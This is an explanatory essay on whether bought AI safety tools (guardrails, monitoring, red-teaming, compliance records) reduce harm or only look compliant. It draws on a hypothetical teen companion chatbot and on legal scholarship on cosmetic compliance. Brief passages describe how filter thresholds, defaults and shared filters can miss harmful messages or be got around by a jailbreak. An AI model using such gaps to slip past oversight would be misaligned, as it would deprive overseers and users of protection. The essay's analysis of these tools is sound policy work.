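# Will third-party safety tools make AI products safer, or only make them look compliant?

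## What safety tools AI companies buy, and what would make them cosmetic

AI safety tooling is software, sometimes combined with human services, that a company buys from an outside vendor to prevent or document harm from a product built on an AI model. It includes filters that block dangerous messages, systems that monitor a product once customers are using it, services that attack a product before launch to find its weak points, and programs that collect records for regulators. These tools can prevent harm, and they can also show a court, customer or regulator that the company made an effort. People disagree about how often the tools that provide this evidence also prevent harm. Scholars have had a similar debate for decades about whether corporate codes of conduct, ethics training and hotlines reduce wrongdoing.

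### The parties, and an example

The model developer trains the model. The deployer, usually a different company, offers a product built on it. The tool vendor sells safety tools to the deployer. Users talk to the product and can be harmed when it fails, though they rarely know which safety tools it uses. A regulator can demand information and punish violations, and an auditor checks whether the deployer does what it claims. An audit is independent only if neither the deployer nor its tool vendor chooses or controls the auditor. One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models, runs ChatGPT on them, and offers a free content filter that other deployers can use.

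A hypothetical deployer makes a companion chatbot, and many of its users are teenagers. Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, defined AI companions as chatbots whose main purpose is to meet social needs such as company, romance or mental health support. The deployer rents its model from a developer and buys a self-harm filter from a tool vendor.

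Companies that offer AI companions have young users. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 8% had used an AI companion, or roughly 200,000 children nationwide, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The companies also have a legal reason to buy a filter, whether or not they care how well it works. Nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbot operators to detect expressions of suicidal thinking and point users to crisis resources, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

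### One message through a guardrail

The filter is a guardrail, software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks, changes or flags it. Suppose a 15-year-old sends the companion a message that hints at suicide.

The text goes first to a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. The classifier in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Three of them concern self-harm, including one for text in which the speaker expresses an intention to harm themselves. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category, but it doesn't measure how much danger the writer is in.

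The tool then compares the probability with a threshold, which the deployer can set. The product from Moderation API, an independent vendor, changes a flag from false to true when the probability reaches the threshold. If the teenager's message scores 0.62, the tool flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

The deployer also decides what happens when a tool flags a message. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway that sits between an application and the model. Liao explains in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that the customer chooses whether to ignore, flag or block each category of hazard. The gateway stops a blocked message before it reaches the model and sends the user an error notice, but it only logs a flagged message and passes it on. It runs the same checks on the model's reply. At launch, Cloudflare's product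 classified messages with Llama Guard, a free model from Meta, so the company that sells a filter may not be the one that trained it. Other tools can put flagged messages in a queue for human reviewers. A flag can also lead a company to contact someone outside it. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm* reports that OpenAI lets ChatGPT users nominate a friend whom it may contact if they seem at risk.

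The vendor supplies a score, but its effect depends mostly on how the deployer uses it. OpenAI tells customers to treat the numbers as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Deployers can easily get some of these choices wrong without noticing. Many chatbots show a reply as the model writes it, but OpenAI scores a reply only once it is complete, so the user has already seen any text the filter flags. The moderation step can also return an error instead of a score, and the deployer has to decide in its own code whether the message then goes through. And because OpenAI keeps upgrading the classifier, a threshold that works now may need resetting a few months later.

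A filter's severity score may also be a poor fit for the product that uses it. The scale in Microsoft's *Harm categories*, a guide to the company's Azure filter, runs from 0 to 7 and rates the consequences of showing a text to somebody. It puts a plea for advice from a grieving person with thoughts of self-harm at level 3, below mockery of suicide victims at level 4. That order suits a forum moderator deciding which posts to leave up, but it is nearly backwards for a companion chatbot, because the plea is the message that most needs an answer. Under Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the self-harm filter acts only from "medium" severity upward, and level 3 falls in the band below. With the default settings, a chatbot's filter would therefore pass the plea along like any other message. That is probably better than blocking it, but any help the user then gets comes from the model's own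 training, not from the purchased filter.

Recall is the share of truly harmful messages that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. If the companion's users send 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them come from someone in real danger, a filter that flags 80 of the 100 has a recall of 80%. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, it adds 999 false alarms, and a reviewer will find one real case in every 13 or 14 flagged messages. Lowering the filter's threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), written for IBM, which sells AI governance software, describes this trade-off. A vendor can therefore make either number look good by letting the other get worse. Real filters have to be tested to find out how they score on both, and a high recall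 would not show what happens after a message is flagged.

### Four kinds of product

Alice, which called itself ActiveFence until 2026, sells deployers a content filter called *WonderFence*. It reviews every prompt and response, and Alice markets it as tailored to the customer's policies, in contrast to the generic filters that come with a model or cloud platform.

Monitoring tools record and examine what a product does after launch. They cover conversations for chatbots, and also actions for agents (programs in which a model does things such as run code or send email). Arcjet (2026), a security vendor, launched a product in September for engineering teams with agents in production.

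Testing services look for failures before users find them. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to see where it breaks. Promptfoo, a testing platform, automates such attacks. OpenAI (2026), which announced in March that it was buying the company, says that over a quarter of the Fortune 500 use Promptfoo. OpenAI lists the risks it covers as prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and agents acting outside policy. Harm to a distressed teenager doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Mpathic, a for-profit firm that leading AI labs pay for advice, tests for risks closer to those in the companion example. Its benchmark puts chatbots through long conversations in scenarios that licensed clinicians write, with both open and subtle signs of risk, according to Axios'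 *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

The fourth kind of tool assembles compliance evidence. Red Hat, the software company, bought Chatterbox Labs for its AIMI platform, which quantifies risk to help organizations validate that their models are safe and comply with regulations around the world.

Vendors also market protective products as a source of compliance evidence. Cloudflare lists "auditing and compliance capabilities" among the benefits of its guardrail, because the guardrail keeps logs. OpenAI expects Promptfoo's reports to help customers document their testing. Alice offers companies that handle children's data "full audit trails for regulatory review". A company that wants only the paperwork can therefore buy the same product as one that wants only the protection, so the purchase alone is little evidence of whether a company's AI is safer.

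### Who sells them in 2026

Start-ups built many of these tools, and larger companies have been buying the start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight buyers, most of them security vendors, that spent more than $2.0 billion on such deals in the eighteen months to September 2025, though the prices it lists, several of them estimates, add up to about $2.5 billion. The largest deal was Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI for $650 million. In November 2026 CrowdStrike announced that it would acquire Fiddler AI, which tests agents and filters their inputs and outputs, and Dreadnode, which runs simulated attacks on agents, for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

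Model developers and deployers, as well as security companies, are buying the makers of safety tools. A model developer acquired Promptfoo, a testing service that other firms use to check products built on models, including the developer's own. In September, Harvey, which makes AI agents for legal work, bought Guardrails AI, whose open-source framework had more than 250,000 downloads a month, and put the start-up's team to work on Harvey's own products (Harvey, 2026). Some tools change hands repeatedly. Varonis, a data security company, bought the AI risk management firm AllTrue.ai in February (TechRepublic, *Varonis Acquires AllTrue to Strengthen AI Security Capabilities*, 2026), and in October Proofpoint agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion (Coker, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026).

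Investors still fund independent vendors. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). But Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects several categories to disappear as separate products. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he says standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time" because gateways and the model providers' own guardrails will absorb it.

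If Care is right, more deployers will have a filter because it came with something else they bought. That could protect users of small products whose makers would never have looked for one. But having a filter would then be weaker evidence that a deployer had thought about it, let alone set its threshold. Who the buyers are also matters. Security companies sell protection against stolen data and hijacked agents, and those harms fall largely on the deployer, which therefore has its own reason to want the tool to work. But when a companion chatbot answers a suicidal teenager badly, the teenager is harmed, and the deployer is affected only through lawsuits, regulators, lost customers or conscience.

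### When a purchase is cosmetic

A compliance program is the internal codes, training, hotlines, monitoring and discipline a firm uses to prevent and detect breaches of law. Safety tools often become part of it. Compliance is cosmetic when these measures make a firm look compliant, and perhaps lower its liability, without reducing the harm they are meant to prevent.

A safety tool is cosmetic if removing it, and changing nothing else, would not lead to more harm. If harm would increase, the tool is real, at least to that extent. The company's motives don't matter, because a filter bought purely to please lawyers can still protect people, and good intentions don't guarantee that a filter works. Accuracy isn't enough either, since a filter can catch every dangerous message and change no outcome. The test measures what the tool adds to everything else in place, including the model's own training,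 so a good filter may add little to a model that already handles crises well.

The test holds the product fixed, so it misses how buying a safety tool can change what a company offers and to whom. Suppose the companion company would never have opened its app to teenagers without a filter it could cite. The filter might pass the test by preventing some harm within the app, even though the decision to buy it exposed more teenagers to the app. The test is also hard to run, since almost nobody turns off a self-harm filter to measure its effect.

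Suppose the companion company signs the same contract but could use the filter in two ways. In the first, its staff test the filter on past conversations and find that users often hint at suicide without naming it, so they set a low threshold for that category. When a message is flagged, the chatbot drops its persona and shows a crisis line, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation soon afterwards. The staff check the threshold again when the vendor upgrades the classifier. Without the filter, some teenagers who hint at suicide would get a playful reply instead of a crisis line and a human review.

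In the other version, the company keeps the default threshold and sets the action to "log", but nobody reads the log. Every quarter, a compliance program uses it to report how many million messages the company screened. Removing the filter would change that report but none of the conversations. Yet either version of the company could truthfully tell a regulator that it screens all messages for self-harm with a specialist vendor's tool.

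A third setting, which is worse than cosmetic, blocks every flagged message and returns an error notice, so a teenager who has just confided in the chatbot gets a refusal. Moderation API's *Self-Harm Detection* warns that blunt removals can compound harm for vulnerable users, and recommends crisis resources and trained reviewers for such content. With this setting, the removal test could show less harm without the tool.

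Differences of this sort appeared when eSafety required four companion services to explain their practices between July and September 2025, though it did not sort the services by whether they had bought or built their detection. Character.AI reported that it directed users to help when it detected self-harm material. Chai said that it used a separate model to answer prompts flagged as inappropriate, trained to tell the user that the text was inappropriate. eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm. Nomi did not either, and it had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. Chub AI had no such staff and did not check prompts for self-harm. After the notices arrived, Chai said it had made or planned changes that included redirecting prompts linked to certain harms in real time. Nomi said it had made or planned changes to its detection of self-harm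 material, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

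## The case that bought safety will be mostly cosmetic

A court that sees only a company's contract with a tool vendor cannot tell whether the company studies its filter's flags or ignores them. People who expect bought safety to be mostly cosmetic think this difficulty shapes what companies buy. Their case comes from legal scholars who studied ethics codes, complaint procedures and privacy software, and parts of it apply very well to a tool that inspects messages, while others hardly apply.

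### Buying what a court can see

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec described how US law reduces or removes a firm's liability for misconduct if the firm can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance program. Such rules appear in fields as different as employment discrimination, securities and environmental law. They follow the model of the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which cut the fines of convicted organizations that had such programs.

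In her account, courts judge these structures from outside, usually after something has gone wrong. A judge can see that a code exists and that employees attended training, but not whether anybody behaved differently afterwards. The signs of an effective program are "easily mimicked". A firm that profits from prohibited conduct can therefore set up the structure, continue the conduct, and pay less if caught. The structure also reassures customers and investors, who might otherwise punish the firm.

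Krawiec draws on the economics of contracts, where both parties may know how much effort one of them is making but be unable to prove it to a court. She thinks that laws, like contracts, leave such gaps, and that the people with the most at stake fill them to suit themselves. At the companion company, the product manager knows that nobody opens the filter's log, but a judge would see a log with millions of entries.

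Two years later, Krawiec added in *Organizational Misconduct* that compliance structures are expensive, but far cheaper than changing how a firm does business. For the companion company, a filter subscription is a modest expense, while closing the app to teenagers would cut its revenue. The same reasoning applies to the choice between filters. Suppose one filter catches half of the dangerous messages, and another catches 90% but costs three times as much and interrupts more conversations. If either would satisfy a court, the company has no legal reason to pay for the better one.

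Krawiec gives two reasons a firm might want a program that doesn't work. Violations can be profitable when penalties are low or detection is rare. They can also benefit managers at the firm's expense. For example, an executive whose bonus depends on this year's user growth may have left by the time the lawsuit arrives.

She doesn't think most managers are cynics, and her complaint about the law also applies to honest firms. A firm whose leadership and incentives already discourage misconduct still has to buy the standard structures, because some employee will eventually break the law and the firm will look negligent without them. Suppose the model that the companion company rents already responds well to suicidal users, but the company buys a filter anyway to avoid looking negligent. If the filter then changes almost nothing, it is cosmetic by the removal test, even though nobody meant to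 deceive anyone.

Krawiec's argument is partly about the burden of proof. She found few studies of whether compliance structures reduce misconduct, and she thought this alone was cause for concern, given how generously the legal system rewards those structures.

A filter can earn a company legal credit, just as an ethics code can, but a filter is easier to test. An expert can run it on a thousand labelled messages and count how many it catches, which nobody can do with an ethics code. Poor recall therefore stays hidden only until someone with authority asks for the test. It is harder to reconstruct what the company did about the flagged messages, and the company holds the settings and logs that an outsider would need.

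### Advisers who sell the remedy

Executives rarely read new laws themselves and instead hear about them from lawyers, consultants and their own compliance staff, a group Krawiec calls legal compliance professionals. She argues that these advisers benefit when the law is vague and the danger looks large, because clients then need more of their help. Caution also protects an adviser's reputation, since clients can blame reassuring advice if they lose a lawsuit but can't tell whether precautions were necessary if they are never sued.

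All of this can happen without dishonesty. Krawiec cites research on self-serving bias, which finds that people's interests affect how they read information even when they are trying to be objective. The bias is stronger when the information is ambiguous, and stronger still when a person endorses someone else's biased opinion. So an exaggerated reading of a vague law can spread through a profession whose members all believe it.

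The best example from Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, concerns wrongful dismissal lawsuits in the 1980s. She and her colleagues compared what different journals told their readers about these suits. Personnel journals and magazines for practicing lawyers exaggerated how common the suits were and how often employees won, while academic law reviews were more measured. A RAND study of the period put the yearly cost of jury trials at $2.56 per worker. The recommended precautions included standardized hiring and firing procedures and protective clauses in employee manuals, which personnel managers and lawyers typically produce.

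Managers have their own reasons to accept such advice. Krawiec argues that they resist readings of the law that limit whom they can hire or fire, and are more receptive to readings that ask for policies and training. Managers and advisers can therefore quickly agree on a structure that keeps the advisers involved and leaves the managers alone.

Donald Langevoort (2017), in *Cultures of Compliance*, described much the same thing more than a decade later. He wrote that consultants and vendors offer corporate leaders "seductive (and often expensive)" products in the name of self-protection, with help from in-house staff who want the budget and status. Practices seem to spread between firms more through pressure to conform than through evidence of what works. He quotes a compliance officer who knew that the company's program was large but added, "We just don't know if it works."

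A tool vendor has an even narrower interest than a lawyer, who can recommend a cheaper remedy and still charge for the advice. In a sales meeting at the companion company, the vendor might explain that a missed suicide could bring a ruinous lawsuit and that its filter deals with the problem. The head of safety would like a bigger budget, and the chief executive would be pleased that the app could stay as it is. The company could buy the filter without anybody asking what share of suicidal teenagers it would catch.

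This case differs from the dismissal scare in two ways, though. The legal risk is more real, since the state laws on companion chatbots explicitly require detection. And exaggerating that risk might even help teenagers, if it frightens a company into buying a filter that works. What would hurt them is a vendor overstating what its filter catches, because the company would then think it had solved the problem. But a buyer could check that claim before signing, which it couldn't do with a personnel manual.

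### How a purchase can become the legal standard

More broadly, Edelman asked why inequality by race and sex persisted at work fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Working Law* (2016), she partly blames a process she called legal endogeneity, in which the law comes to take its meaning from the organizations it is supposed to govern. Ari Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) sets out the stages of this process.

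The process begins with a vague statute, the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination without defining it. Lawyers and personnel managers then tell employers what the statute requires, presenting the task more as avoiding lawsuits than as ending discrimination. Companies respond with policies, diversity offices and complaint procedures that resemble legal institutions. Edelman called these structures symbolic, but she thought they could still be useful, since an equal-opportunity policy can change a workplace if the company takes it seriously. They become merely symbolic when they lack substance, as when a diversity officer has no power or a review board denies every claim.

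After that, employees take complaints to the company's own staff before going to court, and the company's lawyers use the internal procedure against those who sue anyway. Finally, the courts defer to the company's structures. Judges first mention them, later treat them as evidence, and in some cases accept their mere existence as proof that the company did not discriminate.

Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced much of this process in a study of grievance procedures, which Krawiec recounts. They read personnel, management and legal journals from 1964 to 1989. The articles told employers that an internal procedure would reduce complaints to courts and agencies, and that judges would treat the employer more favorably if a complaint reached court. There was little basis for either claim. The procedures had almost no effect on the number of outside complaints. Before 1986, employers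 had cited their procedures as a defense in only thirteen discrimination cases. Only six of the courts showed any willingness to consider that defense, and none of the articles cited those six cases.

Employers adopted the procedures anyway. Then, in a 1986 harassment case against Meritor Savings Bank, the Supreme Court remarked that the bank's defense might have been substantially stronger if its procedure had been better designed. The researchers found 116 later cases in which employers raised the defense. The court indicated in 91% of them that a well-structured procedure could protect an employer, and the procedure did protect the employer in 36%. In 1998 the Supreme Court established a formal defense that rests partly on such procedures. Employers had helped to make the journals' advice correct by following it, although it was wrong when first given.

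These figures are good evidence that a business custom can turn into a legal defense, but much weaker evidence that the custom was cosmetic. Internal complaints rose at employers with grievance procedures, probably because employees felt more comfortable complaining, and Krawiec accepts that nobody knows what happened to discrimination itself. Courts also did not approve every procedure. The Supreme Court noted that Meritor's apparently required the employee to complain first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. In nearly two-thirds of the later cases, the procedure did not protect the employer.

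Something similar could happen to companion chatbots. Suppose a state requires companies to detect suicidal expressions but doesn't say what share of them. Vendors ship their filters with default thresholds, law firms advise clients to use a recognized filter at the recommended settings, and most companies do. When a family sues, the judge has no independent standard for good detection. Krawiec writes that courts short of time and expertise often measure compliance against industry practice and seldom invent an alternative. Running a well-known filter on its defaults would then count as detection. A default like Microsoft's, which doesn't flag some pleas for help, could become the legal standard even though no legislator chose it.

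The stages inside the workplace carry over less well. Under the 1998 defense, an employer also has to show that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure or otherwise avoid the harm. A teenager doesn't file a complaint with a filter and usually doesn't know it exists. The nearest equivalent might be a company arguing that its chatbot displayed a crisis line and the user ignored it.

Krawiec prefers to hold firms liable for misconduct whatever precautions they took, but to reduce the penalty for those that can show afterward that their program uncovered useful information and that they used it to punish the people responsible. Under a similar rule, the companion company would get a smaller penalty if it could prove that a flag led a reviewer to a teenager in danger, but not for merely owning a filter. Critics of strict liability object that a firm that is liable either way may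 prefer not to look for misconduct, since its own records can be used against it. Krawiec thinks rules on legal privilege and rewards for cooperation can address this. The objection has some force for filters, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a log full of unanswered flags as evidence against the firm.

### The precedent in privacy software

The closest precedent is the market for privacy software, which companies bought from outside vendors to comply with new and confusing laws. Waldman studied this market by interviewing vendors, engineers and privacy lawyers, attending their conferences and watching product demonstrations. His ProMarket essay on the research, *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, reports that a trade association listed 51 such vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later. Almost 72% of them at some point claimed that their products achieved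 general compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law. Most of the products addressed no more than two or three of its many requirements. JLINC Labs, which had thirteen employees and no lawyers, said its technology "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation".

Waldman's deeper worry is that engineers often end up interpreting the law. Software can handle only the parts of a law that someone can turn into code, and an engineer often decides what those parts mean. The customer gets a finished product and can't see the legal judgment inside it. Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor, had made a broader version of this argument in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), about the software firms use to manage legal and financial risk. He argued that such systems let programmers interpret legal requirements, hide how uncertain the risks are, and are too opaque for regulators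 to oversee properly.

This step fits guardrails almost exactly. If the companion company flags messages only at a score of 0.8 or above, that threshold determines what counts in its app as a suicidal expression under the state's law. An engineer may have picked it to limit false alarms, or may never have changed the vendor's setting. The company's lawyer sees a dashboard showing that self-harm detection is on. Waldman also points out that large companies can test vendors' products and have them adapted, while smaller ones have less choice, so a small companion start-up would probably take whatever settings it was given.

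Waldman found that staff inside technology companies often treated privacy as a formality. One former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A deputy general counsel said that many of the programs he had seen dealt mainly with risks to the organization, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. When the Federal Trade Commission required Google to get an outside assessment of its privacy program, the redacted report supported its conclusions almost entirely with Google's own statements.

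Waldman discusses evidence on the other side. Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading chief privacy officers and found that they treated the law as a minimum and spoke of their duty to customers. Waldman replies that the engineers who build the products often have other priorities, so the products don't always reflect the officers' good intentions. The companion company could fail in the same way. Its head of safety might write a careful policy for suicidal users, while the engineer who connects the filter lets messages through whenever it returns an error.

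Waldman's research shows what vendors promised and how people in the industry talked about their work. It doesn't measure whether the software made users' privacy better or worse, so it can't settle how much of that software was cosmetic. Waldman himself thinks outsourcing can be useful when an outside firm has expertise that a start-up lacks. Many of the products he describes also exist to produce records and templates, so they resemble tools that assemble compliance evidence more than a filter that acts on a message.

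### Programs that make misconduct easier

Todd Haugh (2017) goes further in *The Criminalization of Compliance*, arguing that some compliance programs increase the misconduct they are meant to prevent. Most people who commit corporate crimes think of themselves as good people, he argues, so they need to justify the crime to themselves before they act. Programs modelled on criminal law help them do this. When the rules are vague and overlapping, the monitoring is aggressive and the punishments are inconsistent, employees stop seeing the program as legitimate and can more easily tell themselves that breaking a rule isn't really wrong.

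His main example is Intel. In 2001 the *Harvard Business Review* praised the chip maker's antitrust program, in which company lawyers seized employees' files at random and outside lawyers cross-examined executives in front of their colleagues. Intel later paid its competitor AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims of anticompetitive behavior. New York's attorney general also sued, quoting emails in which executives asked colleagues to delete messages after reading them. The complaint alleged that the program's effect was "to school Intel executives in cover-up, rather than compliance".

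Intel settled the case for $6.5 million without having to change how it did business, so the accusation was never proved. The emails also fit Haugh's theory only loosely. They suggest that executives had learned what investigators look for, not that they had persuaded themselves they were doing nothing wrong.

Haugh's argument is the step in the case that fits automatic software least. A classifier has no self-image and no opinion about whether the rules are fair, and it will score the teenager's message the same way however the company's staff feel about the program. The argument can apply only to the people around the filter. A reviewer who closes false alarms all day may decide that the flags are meaningless and start closing them unread. A product manager who would otherwise hesitate to make the character more seductive may go ahead, expecting the filter to catch anything serious. Both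 examples extend Haugh's idea, and he offers no evidence about either.

The employee programs in this literature also work differently from a guardrail. Training and codes achieve nothing unless people change what they do, whereas a filter set to block keeps blocking even if nobody at the company cares. The prediction that bought safety will be cosmetic is therefore strongest for tools whose output a person has to read, such as logs, flags, test reports and compliance dashboards, and weaker for tools that act by themselves. Blocking may be enough to stop a chatbot from leaking a credit card number, but it isn't enough to help a teenager who has just hinted at suicide. Software can automatically show her a crisis line, but if she needs someone to read the conversation and follow up, the company has to keep paying a person to do that long after it buys the filter.

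## The case that bought safety will be real

The law professor Amitai Aviram replied to Krawiec's 2005 article in the same issue of the journal, with *In Defense of Imperfect Compliance Programs* (2005). He accepted two of her main premises: that courts can't measure how well a compliance program works, and that firms often profit from their employees' misconduct. He still thought many firms would choose programs that work, and that the law should give credit for them.

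### Penalties outside the courtroom

Aviram first argues that a judge who can't tell which of two programs is better can still recognize one that does nothing, so a firm that wants legal credit has to make its program at least partly effective. The program then prevents some misconduct and makes the rest less profitable. For some firms, the remaining misconduct is no longer worth the risk of getting caught. At the companion company, a judge would notice a missing self-harm filter, but probably not a threshold that was set too high.

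Aviram puts more weight on penalties that no court imposes. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost many of its clients after the Enron scandal, well before it faced any legal sanction. He gives the example of an imaginary company, Acme, which gains $5 from misconduct. A program that stops the misconduct costs $3, and a sham program costs $1. The court imposes a penalty of $10, or $5 if Acme has either program, because the court can't tell the real one from the sham. Boycotts by customers and employees cost Acme another $6 if it has no program and $3 if it has the sham, because only some of them see through it.

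With the sham, Acme gains $5 and pays $1, $5 and $3, for a net loss of $4. With the working program, it loses only the program's $3 cost. The first column below gives Aviram's results, and the other two follow from his numbers.

| Acme's net loss | Court gives credit, public reacts | Court gives credit, public doesn't react | Court gives no credit, public doesn't react |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | $11 | $5 | $5 |
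| Sham program | $4 | $1 | $6 |
| Working program | $3 | $3 | $3 |

Without the boycotts, Acme would buy the sham program. Aviram accepts that the result depends on the numbers he chose. The last column is a bigger problem for his argument, because if the court ignored programs, as Krawiec proposed, Acme would choose the working one even if no customer cared. But the example assumes that all misconduct is discovered, and Aviram's main objection to Krawiec's rule is that it encourages firms to hide misconduct.

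How much customers can do also depends on who they are. A bank that rents an AI agent can test it before signing and leave if it fails, but a teenager can't test a companion app's filter, and her parents may not know she uses the app. Aviram concedes that a firm can avoid these penalties by seeming effective, and that this may work better than being effective.

Aviram also argues that a program can do good even if it prevents nothing. People tend to overestimate risks that get a lot of publicity. If 5% of companies commit fraud but investors believe half do, investors will pass up good investments, and a program that reassures them leaves them better off. He calls this a placebo effect. He admits that people can be reassured too much. If a new law cuts a risk from 10% to 9% but people think it is now 5%, they will take chances they would otherwise have refused. He thinks this is unlikely,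 because politicians and executives usually reassure people only about risks the public already exaggerates.

A safety badge on the companion app might reassure a parent who was needlessly afraid of it, but it might also persuade a parent to stop checking on a child who is in trouble. Even when the reassurance is warranted, the filter prevents no harm, so by the removal test Aviram is defending some cosmetic compliance rather than showing that the tools make products safer.

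### Credit for looking

Aviram's objection to Krawiec's rule comes from Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). A firm that has to pay for every offense its employees commit, whatever it did to stop them, has good reason to make offenses harder to commit, but less reason to look for them, because what it finds can become evidence against it.

In another of their examples, a securities firm could record its brokers' phone calls. Without recording, five brokers commit fraud and the authorities catch one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With recording, three brokers commit fraud, but the authorities catch half of them, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of recording. Fraud falls by 40%, but the firm is worse off. A larger fine would make recording even worse for the firm.

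They would therefore charge a firm much less if it had monitored, investigated and reported properly, but it would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an offense does $1 million of damage and is detected half the time, even a firm that did everything right would pay $2 million for each offense detected. Otherwise, they argue, a firm with a good program could avoid paying for the harm its business causes and would do too much of that business. Under their rule, the companion company would get a discount for monitoring its chatbot well, but it would still pay for the harm from opening the app to teenagers.

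This is closer to Krawiec's position than it first appears, since she would also reduce the penalty for a firm whose program turned up useful information. She differs from Arlen and Kraakman mainly on whether courts can judge monitoring. They expect that courts often can, and they think even a badly specified duty would produce some monitoring, while strict liability might produce none. They add that courts find recording equipment easier to assess than human effort. That favors safety tools, but courts may also give credit for the equipment alone. A court can check, as they point out, whether the securities firm taped every call, but a broker may doubt that anybody will review the tapes.

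Their theory fits chatbots less well than brokers. A broker may behave better because someone might be listening, but a log doesn't deter a chatbot. Until somebody acts on the log, it only adds to the evidence against the company. A company that is liable either way might buy a filter that blocks messages and keep no record of what happened afterwards. That is a good reason to give legal credit for keeping records and acting on them, but a much weaker reason to give it for owning a filter.

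Arlen and Kraakman also raise a problem for Aviram. They point out that market penalties work like strict liability, because customers who leave after a scandal don't consider how hard the firm had looked for problems. A company that fears bad publicity may therefore prefer not to look for them.

Legal credit doesn't fully solve this problem. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) argue that executives may sincerely hope their compliance programs work and still rationally avoid testing them, because they fear what a test might reveal. They call the result a "compliance trap". If the companion company already gets credit for its filter, it has little to gain from learning that the filter misses half the dangerous messages.

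### What a vendor can do that its customers can't

So far these arguments would apply to an ethics code as well as to a filter, but software has some further advantages. A company with one chatbot sees only the attacks on that chatbot, while a vendor with a thousand customers can see a new jailbreak at one of them on Monday and update the filter for all the others on Tuesday. The vendor can also spread costs that no customer could afford alone, such as paying clinicians to label thousands of messages. An AI companion start-up with five employees could not build an equivalent filter. Without a vendor, it would probably rely on the model's own training and perhaps a list of banned words.

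Software also checks every message, while a code of conduct depends on people remembering it. If the companion's users send 100,000 messages a day, a person reading them at five seconds each would need about 139 hours, which is the work of about 17 people on eight-hour shifts without a break. A filter can check them all at any hour and at little cost.

But it repeats its mistakes just as reliably. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical insurance claims, as when a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes an entire defective run. A filter shared by many companies could fail in the same way. If it doesn't recognize a new slang term for suicide, every app that relies on the filter will miss that term, and anyone who finds a way around the filter in one app can try the same trick in the others.

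The vendor also has to hear about failures to learn from them. When someone hijacks a company's agent or steals its data, the company has a strong reason to complain to the vendor. When a filter misses a teenager's hint, the chatbot keeps talking, and the company may never find out. Vendors therefore probably learn faster about harms to their customers than about harms to their customers' users.

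### The example of known abuse images

Matching known child abuse images is the best existing example of a pooled tool. Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, review an image or video at least three times before confirming that it shows abuse. Software then converts the file into a hash, a string of characters that identifies it. Companies compare the hashes of files on their services with a shared list of these hashes, so they can find known images without anyone having to look at them again.

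NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose staff grade every image by eye, had a list of 3,224,085 hashes and 54 subscribing members, according to its *All-time hash data*. In 2025 the IWF launched a tool that gives smaller platforms and start-ups free access to its list, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Internet Watch Foundation reports record levels of child sexual abuse webpages* (2025). The European Commission says PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, is also free.

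Pooling works well here because the same images keep coming back. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Companies reported 29.4 million images in 2025, and only 48% of them were unique. A company that joins benefits from every judgment analysts have already made.

Self-harm messages are much harder to filter than known abuse images. People have already judged those images before the software runs, and the judgment hardly depends on context or country, since material that meets Interpol's baseline standard is illegal in all 196 member countries. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that changing a single pixel defeats an exact match, but tools like PhotoDNA can recognize slightly altered copies. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a teenager might hint at suicide, and "I can't do this anymore" may be about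 homework. A company can also remove and report an abuse image, whereas removing a suicidal teenager's message may make things worse.

The European Parliament drew a similar line in *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, a 2026 position on the rules that let companies scan private messages. It wanted to limit detection of grooming and previously unknown images to cases where someone had already made a concrete report. The legal basis for all such voluntary scanning in the EU lapsed on 3 April 2026, and lawmakers later restored it until April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*.

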